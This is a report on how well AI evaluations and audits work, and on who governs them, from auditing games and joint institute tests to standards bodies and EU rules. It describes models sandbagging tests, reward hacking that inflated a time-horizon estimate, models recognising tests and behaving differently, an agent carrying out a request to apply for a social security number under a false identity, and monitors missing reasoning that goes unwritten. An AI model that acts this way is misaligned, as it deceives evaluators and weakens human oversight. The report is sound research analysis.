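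| The same, with the best extra tool | AI auditor | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Sabotage in 22 research records | 25 people | 51% of audits | 31% of audits |
| Any hidden trait in an ordinary model | AI auditor | None to find | 47% to 92%, depending on the prompt |

Taylor and colleagues warn that their game was too small to estimate error rates. The auditors found one flaw out of two, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The false alarms are more informative. The auditors raised them on all three harmless models, which implies a false alarm rate of at least 29% for similar models and auditors. But the organisers designed the game to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary models could be lower.

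The sandbagging team did not do steadily better with more access. In the second stage it caught the model it had missed earlier, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other. Its most useful technique, which it did not have time to try on every model, was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see whether its score rose. This brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. An evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof.

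False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. Suppose one in 100 research projects is sabotaged and auditors perform as they did in the trial. Out of 10,000 projects, they would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged ones and about 3,070 of the 9,900 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged. The trial used roughly equal numbers of sabotaged and honest projects, so a flag in the trial was much more likely to be right.

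The AI auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the traits. Averaged across its tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. A single detection rate would therefore be misleading, as it was for ultrasonic inspection of different steels. It is also unclear which group is most like a model that develops a bad trait by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than such a model, because deliberately training in one narrow trait tends to leave clear traces.

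The AI auditor sometimes had a tool that showed it the right evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion, much like the pipe inspectors who recorded echoes from many cracks but dismissed them as harmless. For example, one model wrote more and more enthusiastically as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the auditor misread it as flattery. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because it led models to report faults they did not have and the auditor followed these false leads.

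Automated auditors can also report flaws that don't exist. When the ordinary model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was nothing hidden only 8% of the time. It usually concluded that the model was trying to keep users engaged, which is vague enough to apply to almost any chatbot.

### Trials between government institutes

A round-robin trial tests whether different laboratories get the same result from the same method. Government AI institutes have run several joint exercises that partly answer this question. In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members tested one model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United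 Kingdom, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

The network has since changed its name. Its report on a third exercise, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), covers AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out tasks. One part tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. Two other AI models judged whether the agents had acted safely, and people then made their own judgements.

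One of two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the people. Some of their verdicts were plainly wrong, such as treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Other cases were debatable, and people disagreed among themselves about, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The percentages therefore measure disagreement, and the judges' true error rate is unknown. This matters because evaluators now use AI judges to score many more results than people could read.

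The other part of the exercise tested how much an evaluator's choices affect a model's score on hacking puzzles. The British, European and Australian participants ran two models under different settings. The choice of benchmark affected scores most, while removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's score but not the other's.

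Results also varied between attempts under the same conditions. On the easier of two benchmarks, one model had mixed results on 57% of the puzzles, solving each on some of its ten attempts but not all, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. An evaluator who allows only one attempt can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do. If a model solves a puzzle on 20% of attempts, a single attempt will miss the ability 80% of the time, but ten independent attempts will all fail only 11% of the time (0.8^10). Letting the models use more text made much less difference, with little gain beyond a million *tokens*, the short chunks of text that models process.

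These exercises only partly tested whether institutes agree, because Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks while the others mostly checked translations and judged results. The closest thing to a proper round-robin trial came in June 2026, when Singapore and South Korea each built their own system for running the same 12 office and customer service scenarios. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) compares the results for three models. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent completed the task correctly and handled all the data safely.

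| Who wrote the scenarios | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five percentage points of each other, which is encouraging. The sixth, model B on Singapore's scenarios, has a much larger gap. If every run were independent, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in 100 comparisons. However, each figure comes from ten runs of only six scenarios, so the runs were not independent and the gap is less surprising than that. The table also omits some disagreement. On the Korean scenarios, model C met 90% of the criteria for correct work in Singapore's runs but only 74% in South Korea's.

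The two systems simulated users and tools differently and had different rules for stopping a long run. Singapore excluded 17 unfinished runs from its results, while South Korea had none to exclude. Baek and colleagues kept such differences on purpose, to see the same problem under different conditions. This made the trial more realistic, but it is hard to tell which difference caused the gap. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and AI judge, so their results could agree and still be wrong if the judge made a systematic mistake.

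### Comparing a test with a real outcome

Even if every laboratory got the same score, someone would still have to show that the score predicted something outside the test. This is important in biology, where developers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Leading models have outscored experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But these tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires, or whether a beginner would ask the model the right questions and understand its answers.

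*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had received AI help, and independent assessors judged the work. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Anyone using the models' written test scores to predict how much they would help beginners would have expected a clearer effect.

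A result like this doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Suppose a trial of this size divides people evenly between two groups, and 10% succeed without AI. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27% with AI, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, even though that would mean 50% more successes.

The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, so it provides little evidence of how much today's models could help a novice. It remains useful as a check on the written tests. To learn what score on those tests should cause concern, researchers would need to repeat such trials with models that score differently. Toxicologists faced a similar problem when they had many results from mice but few from people.

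### When a model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It weakens the evidence that good behaviour in a test provides, because the model may behave differently when it is not being tested. A pipe, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, although its inspectors may try harder in a trial than on an ordinary shift.

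To see by how much, suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. A harmless model always passes the test. A dangerous one fails with probability *d* if it can't tell that it is being tested, but always behaves well if it can, which happens with probability *r*. The chance that a dangerous model passes is then

1 − *d*(1 − *r*)

Let *d* be 90%. If the model can never recognise a test, a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time, and a pass reduces the probability of danger from 10% to

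(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

If a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time, it passes 82% of the time, and the probability that a model is dangerous after passing is still about 8%. The evaluators would learn almost nothing from a pass, even though their test is excellent when the model doesn't recognise it.

Nobody has a reliable value for *r*. In one experiment, models distinguished records of evaluations from records of ordinary conversations better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues objected that sorting records is different from knowing one's own situation. They pointed out that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether the computer running it is indoors.

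That objection to the word "know" is fair, but the calculation above depends on whether the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Evaluators could measure this by giving the model the same choice in settings that look more or less artificial.

In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation. The network noted at least two cases in English for one model and five for the other. One agent carried out a request to invent a false identity and apply for a social security number, then advised using such simulations responsibly. The artificial setting may have made this agent behave worse than it would have in real life. Evaluation awareness can therefore make both good and bad behaviour hard to interpret. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum estimate of this awareness, because a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning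 them.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. A person or another AI model can read these steps for signs of cheating, deception or evaluation awareness. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) describes this method in its subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of the competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits.

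They agreed that the method was promising, but there was already evidence that written reasoning could be incomplete. In one type of experiment, researchers include a hint about the answer in a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they know the hint affected it and can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Models often left it out.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. A model's reasoning may leave out information the monitor needs, it may present that information in a way that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. A better monitor can help with a misreading but can't recover information that was never written down. The paper reports that developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, but leaves open how well the improvement would last through further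 training.

The errors of a particular monitor are easier to measure. When the UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its capability tests, it repeatedly adjusted an automated monitor to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. Its estimate of missed cases may still be too low, because it was based only on cheating that people had managed to spot. The institute also found that a configuration error had made one task impossible, so an honest failure on it would have been no evidence about the model's ability.

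There is no general error rate for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, and any rate researchers measure may soon be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to judge how oversight might change. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by October 2026 recent frontier models had improved enough at solving problems without written reasoning to cast doubt on the method's future. If a model can work out an answer without writing down the steps, a monitor may have nothing to check.

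## Who is trying to agree on AI evaluation methods

Researchers have measured few error rates for AI evaluations, but governments, companies and independent evaluators have begun to agree on how to run evaluations and report the results. They agree much less about how well particular methods work and are still arguing about who should do the testing and on what terms.

### The International Network

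The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint testing exercises, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they met researchers and companies in San Diego. The host was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models. Two months later the Network published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute):

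1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
2. Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat them.
3. Test a model at its best or in ordinary use, depending on the purpose.
4. Check the quality of both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Report each evaluation separately, including how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities.
6. Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
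7. Strengthen validity, for example by reporting uncertainty and testing in realistic conditions.
8. Consider different languages and cultures.

These points concern how to plan, run and report an evaluation, and they include no particular test or error rate. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus" that reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. The United States had political as well as scientific aims, since the announcement says CAISI takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence.

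Neither institute's account records who objected to a draft point or how the members dealt with the objection. The remaining disagreements appear as five open questions. Individual members have since offered answers, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises some of them. The Canadian answers below come from *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's industry department.

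| Open question | A member's answer |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | Canada: say which risks or opportunities the evaluation is about |
| What should evaluators do first when time and money are short? | France: work out which decision the results will inform, then begin with light tests |
| What should they share, and what should they withhold? | Canada: share as much as possible, except dangerous data, methods of attack and some test questions |
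| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada: flexible enough to suit different kinds of evaluation |
| How should they test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and combine automatic scoring with human judgement |

Each answer comes from one institute, so these are proposals and not yet a consensus. The question about sharing is difficult because publishing test questions lets other people find mistakes in them but also lets developers train models on them later. The Canadian institute suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to the model's developer. It accepts that evaluators still disagree about how many questions to keep private.

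### The Network's first guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers existing tests that software can score, often with another AI model as the judge. It recommends, for example, that evaluators choose a benchmark of suitable difficulty, run each question several times, keep full records, and compare the AI judge's scores with people's on a representative sample.

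The most specific advice is about capability elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to perform at its best. Evaluators often reword their instructions or change the model's settings to see whether the score rises. The Network advises them to divide the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% of the total for making adjustments, and the other 20% to 30% for the score they report. It calls failing to do this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

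For example, suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of the instructions on 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with every version. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 59% by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about nine percentage points. If the evaluator tested the same version on new questions, its expected score would be 50%.

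Scoring a model only on the questions kept back also makes the result less precise, because there are fewer of them. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If the evaluator has kept only 25 questions for the final score and the model gets 20 right, the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

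The guidance doesn't cover how to build new evaluations or how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and *propensity* evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Searching a model for hidden flaws and testing whether it would scheme are outside its scope too. The Network has therefore agreed first on the easier part of the subject. According to the guidance, many of the practices also apply to AI agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for the particular difficulties of testing agents. The members plan to work on agents next.

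The bibliography lists 27 works, including the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, several statistical papers and some of the members' own publications. These works give good reasons to worry about problems such as leaked test questions, but the guidance does not estimate how much any recommended practice improves an evaluation. On evaluation awareness, it advises evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. How to measure this unspoken awareness is still an open research question.

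### Comments, votes and memberships

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI on automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft reflects CAISI's experience of testing models with leading American AI organisations, as well as research on measurement. The guidance is voluntary. NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established.

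Anyone could comment during the 60 days to 31 March 2026, but CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders cannot easily see all the objections or check how CAISI responded to them. Some commenters published their own letters. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and other civil society groups welcomed the draft and asked CAISI to strengthen and expand it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents.

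NIST has made different commitments about publishing the comments it receives on two related documents. It is preparing a "zero draft" on testing AI systems, an early text meant to feed into formal standards, and told contributors that their comments on the outline would go on the public record. In August 2026 it published a draft framework, AI 200-2, that covers systems ranging from simple statistical models to agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST (2026) said only that it might release the comments on that draft.

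SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has the most formal procedure. It follows the same rules for comments and votes as the committee behind IEC 61508. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can conform to it without anyone showing that the company's safety tests are accurate. NIST intends its zero draft to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing.

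Companies have created their own bodies too. OpenAI and three competitors set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety practices. More recently, OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and other frameworks into detailed criteria, so that third parties can check whether a model or product conforms.

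Appia could make it much easier for one organisation to rely on another's checks. But a conformity check can only show that a developer met the criteria. If the criteria require an evaluation that misses most dangerous models, an assessor could apply them correctly and still certify a dangerous model. Fenton and Neil made a similar complaint about software standards.

OpenAI also participates in SC 42 and in a NIST-led consortium on AI. Such overlaps help the bodies avoid contradicting one another, but they also mean that endorsements from several bodies may not be independent, because the same few companies may have recommended the practice to each.

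### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contains more experimental results than the government guidance. It is one company's advice, based on its work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI hopes it will inform national and international standards.

The playbook distinguishes three claims that an evaluation might support: that a model has some ability, that its safeguards resist a certain kind of attack, or that it outperforms another model. The choice of *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory, should depend on the claim. To compare two models, evaluators should give both the same harness or the same fixed set of harnesses. To find the most a model could do, they should use the strongest credible harness.

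OpenAI supports this advice with examples, such as a UK AISI hacking evaluation in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even that score was a lower bound on what the model could do. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model further.

A second example is the *time horizon* used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it should complete with a given success rate. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People reviewing the results found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or scoring instead of doing the work. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours.

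In a third example, the evaluation company Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that high scores might lead developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. This makes the good result less reassuring.

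These cases show that an evaluator's choices can change a result by a factor of two, which is a strong reason to report those choices. They do not show how often evaluators notice when something has gone wrong. The people who checked METR's results may have missed other shortcuts, in which case the corrected estimate would still be too high. To measure how many shortcuts checkers miss, someone would need to plant known cases of reward hacking among the records.

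OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when repeated attempts are possible. A model that rarely succeeds can still pose a risk. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker would expect to pay only $1,000 for a success.

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its coding agent. This is reasonable because customers often use the models that way, but it also gives OpenAI influence over how outsiders test its products. OpenAI leaves open how to evaluate propensity, so the playbook does not settle the dispute over scheming studies.

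### Evidence about particular methods

NIST has directly tested at least one named method. Its report AI 800-3 compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It found that *generalised linear mixed models*, which can allow for some questions being harder than others, often quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques did. Evaluators can use this finding to get more from their data, but not to determine whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about.

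In July 2026 NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, this should give more rigorous results than ordinary public benchmarks. Keeping the data secret stops a model from learning the answers in advance. But the programme is a blind test of the models. A blind trial of the evaluation method would also need models whose true abilities or flaws the organisers already knew.

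CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". They also list as an open question how well pre-release tests predict a model's risks and effects after release. An answer would bear directly on whether the tests work as safety assurance, because developers and regulators use them to decide whether a model should be released.

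Participants at a Washington workshop in October 2025 identified the same need. The Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley brought together more than 40 people from government, universities, companies and civil society to discuss AI agents. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that there was no agreed definition of an agent. Some definitions emphasise tool use, others the ability to plan and act, and others continual learning.

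Tabassi and colleagues recommend describing how autonomous a system is, how it learns and how far it pursues goals, without settling on one definition. This lets research continue, and a fixed definition might soon be out of date. But two laboratories that mean different things by "autonomous" could disagree about a result without realising why. The workshop's summary also calls for research on whether evaluations predict performance in real use, and on how to pay for independent testing. The organisers planned further meetings at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley in 2026. Brookings lists standardised benchmarks and open-source evaluation tools among the project's intended outputs.

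### Borrowing the authority of standards

Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, information scientists at the University of Michigan, think AI evaluations already have more authority than they deserve. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026), they explain that formal standards gain their authority from technical knowledge, agreement among experts and, often, a recognised body that oversees the process. Companies and officials describe AI evaluations in similar language, but developers often create the tests by themselves.

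Abdu and Jacobs argue that in other fields, a committee agrees on a standard and people then use tests to check whether products meet it. In AI, the tests came first and have taken the place of the standard. A company can design a test of its own product and present the result as proof of safety. In doing so, it also claims expertise in the test's subject, such as elections or child protection. Since nobody has agreed which tests suit which purpose, a company can choose the ones that make its product look good.

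Abdu and Jacobs cite, among other examples, Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and called for more funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and putting the industry's experts at the centre. Amodei's description of the science was accurate, though his testimony may have had that effect. CAISI's researchers and many critics of the industry have said much the same about the science.

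Abdu and Jacobs want meaningful standards to come before evaluations, and they want people affected by AI to help write those standards. They acknowledge that large companies have sometimes used standards committees to keep out competitors. They also doubt that turning evaluations into formal standards would remove political choices, such as whose safety a test should cover.

People arguably have to develop shared practices before they can write good standards, and NIST and OpenAI both present their guidance as groundwork of this kind. Cotra (2026) supports this view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of how AI might escape human control is so young that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try. Companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to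 do well on them. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

Experience in other fields supports the reply's point about order. ASME's detailed inspection rules and the aviation committee's MC/DC requirement both came before the studies that tested them. If a committee made today's AI evaluations compulsory, it could similarly protect an untested method and give companies less reason to look for a better one.

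But the reply does not address the complaint about authority. A guide to good practice does little harm if everyone treats it as provisional. Problems arise when a company says its model "passed" an evaluation and the public assumes experts have agreed on what passing means. Toxicologists avoided some of this confusion by agreeing in 1996 on the principles for validating a new test, before they had agreed on most of the tests.

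Abdu and Jacobs are also right that who takes part is a separate question from timing. The published accounts of the San Diego meeting mention researchers, companies and technical organisations, while civil society groups joined the later meeting in Seoul. People without technical training have much more to contribute on which harms a test should look for and how many missed cases are acceptable than on how to calculate a confidence interval.

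### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, attention moved from how to run evaluations to who should be allowed inside AI companies to run them. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, and several company leaders said AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump all stood in the way.

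On 12 September Anthropic said it was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI also called for companies to *embed* evaluators, or let an outside organisation work inside the company. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were meanwhile discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves.

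At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House that included independent audits. The commitment's main weakness is that the companies are still regulating themselves, as reflected in Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

On 18 September, before the White House commitment, the AI Evaluator Forum had answered the companies' calls to embed evaluators with an open letter that more than 100 people signed. The Forum works on standards for third-party evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

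- Evaluators should be independent. The company should not own them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should publish their methods and findings. The company may remove sensitive material, but only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy.
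- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. These heads know the practical problems well, but the proposal could bring work to some of their organisations. The conditions also allow companies to pay their evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. An evaluator that relies on one company's money may still worry about losing the next contract, so the Forum asks for secure funding.

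The second condition is unusual because it protects disagreement. The Mayfield case showed that agreement between examiners is weak evidence when each knows what the last one concluded. Evaluators who reach their conclusions separately and publish their differences give readers a better idea of how much those conclusions depend on judgement.

The Forum has also written standard terms for evaluations, AEF-1. It cites METR's *frontier risk report* of May 2026 as an early example of their use. Common terms would help readers compare such assessments, because readers could see how much access and editorial control each evaluator had. But an evaluator can be fully independent and still use a method that misses most problems.

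### Whether access produces evidence

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators who can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers are more likely to notice when it behaves well only for the test.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the opposing concern that companies could admit outsiders without anyone learning much of use. The few trials so far suggest that access helps only if evaluators know how to use it. More access did not steadily improve the auditors' results in the sandbagging game, and people with full project records still missed about half of the sabotage in another trial.

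These positions are compatible. Evaluators need access to use some of the most promising methods and to find out how well those methods work on the latest models, but even with access they still need to show that their methods can find real problems. Companies could help by letting evaluators practise on models with planted flaws before they examine a new model.

Another problem is whether evaluators are independent. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, accepts that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry. It calls for research outside the industry that covers concerns such as privacy as well as national security. In October, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's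 approach would create meaningful oversight. As long as access is voluntary, a company can choose its evaluators and later change the terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni are the first two names on the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

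The researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

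Both sides could be partly right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and an employee might break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

Even so, the case points to a gap in the conditions the Forum had published three weeks earlier. The Forum asks companies to let evaluators speak candidly with staff and to protect evaluators from retaliation, but not to protect staff from it. An employee who knows about a weakness in a safety test may not tell an evaluator if it is unclear which conversations the company allows.

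## What the law accepts as evidence about frontier AI

Lawmakers have begun to require evaluations of frontier AI before experts have agreed on which evaluations work. They could write particular methods into law, appoint a body to choose them, or let the company or its auditor choose. Most rules so far let the company choose.

| Rule | Status | Who chooses the evaluation methods |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The company, which may have to justify its choice to officials |
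| US executive order on frontier AI | Signed in June 2026, voluntary for companies | Government agencies, which run classified tests of hacking ability |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress | In committee in September 2026 | Each licensed verifier, if an official approves its plan |

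### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which presupposes that such protocols exist. The details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Companies can sign the Code or show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

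Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text. Companies that sign must carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Code gives eight kinds of method as examples, including benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, but none of them is compulsory. It is more specific about how to carry out an evaluation:

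- The results must be accurate within the test, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible.
- Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse them, and must reduce the risk that the model hides what it can do.
- They need suitable qualifications, access and computing power, and enough time. For most risks and methods, 20 business days is appropriate.
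- Independent outsiders must evaluate the model as well as the company's own staff, with two exceptions.

These requirements are stricter than common practice. For example, the Code suggests large samples and significance tests to show that results are accurate, while few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used significance tests. But a company can support its claim that a test is informative about the real world by documenting how test conditions differ from real ones. Both sides in the dispute over missile accuracy could have listed the differences between Pacific and Arctic flights, and they would still have disagreed about which ones mattered.

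The Code sets no minimum detection rate and does not require companies to try their evaluations on models with known flaws. It comes closest to requiring a track record in its rules on safety margins, which require a company to allow for possible errors in its assessments. One example of what to consider is the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To measure that, a company would have to compare its past conclusions with what its models later did.

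One exception to the outside evaluation requirement also depends on the accuracy of tests. A company can skip the evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model it has already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. This saves effort when a company releases a weaker version of an old model, but a model that deliberately underperformed on the benchmarks could also meet that condition. The exception does not apply if the company knows of a difference that makes the new model riskier, but the company may not know about a hidden ability.

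### Who decides what is state of the art

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and goes beyond best practice. A company may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. These few competitors could therefore settle among themselves what counts as best practice. They have less control over the forefront of research, but methods there are often too new for anyone to have measured how well they work. For example, an AI auditor that questions a model about hidden flaws is more advanced than a fixed list of questions, but the one that Sheshadri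 and colleagues tested often missed planted traits.

The company first judges for itself whether its methods are state of the art. It must record its reasons and show them on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office disagrees and the Commission fines the company, the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Judges could then face a question like the one Maryland's highest court faced over firearms evidence, with fewer studies to help them. The drafters asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops, which would help companies and courts make these judgements.

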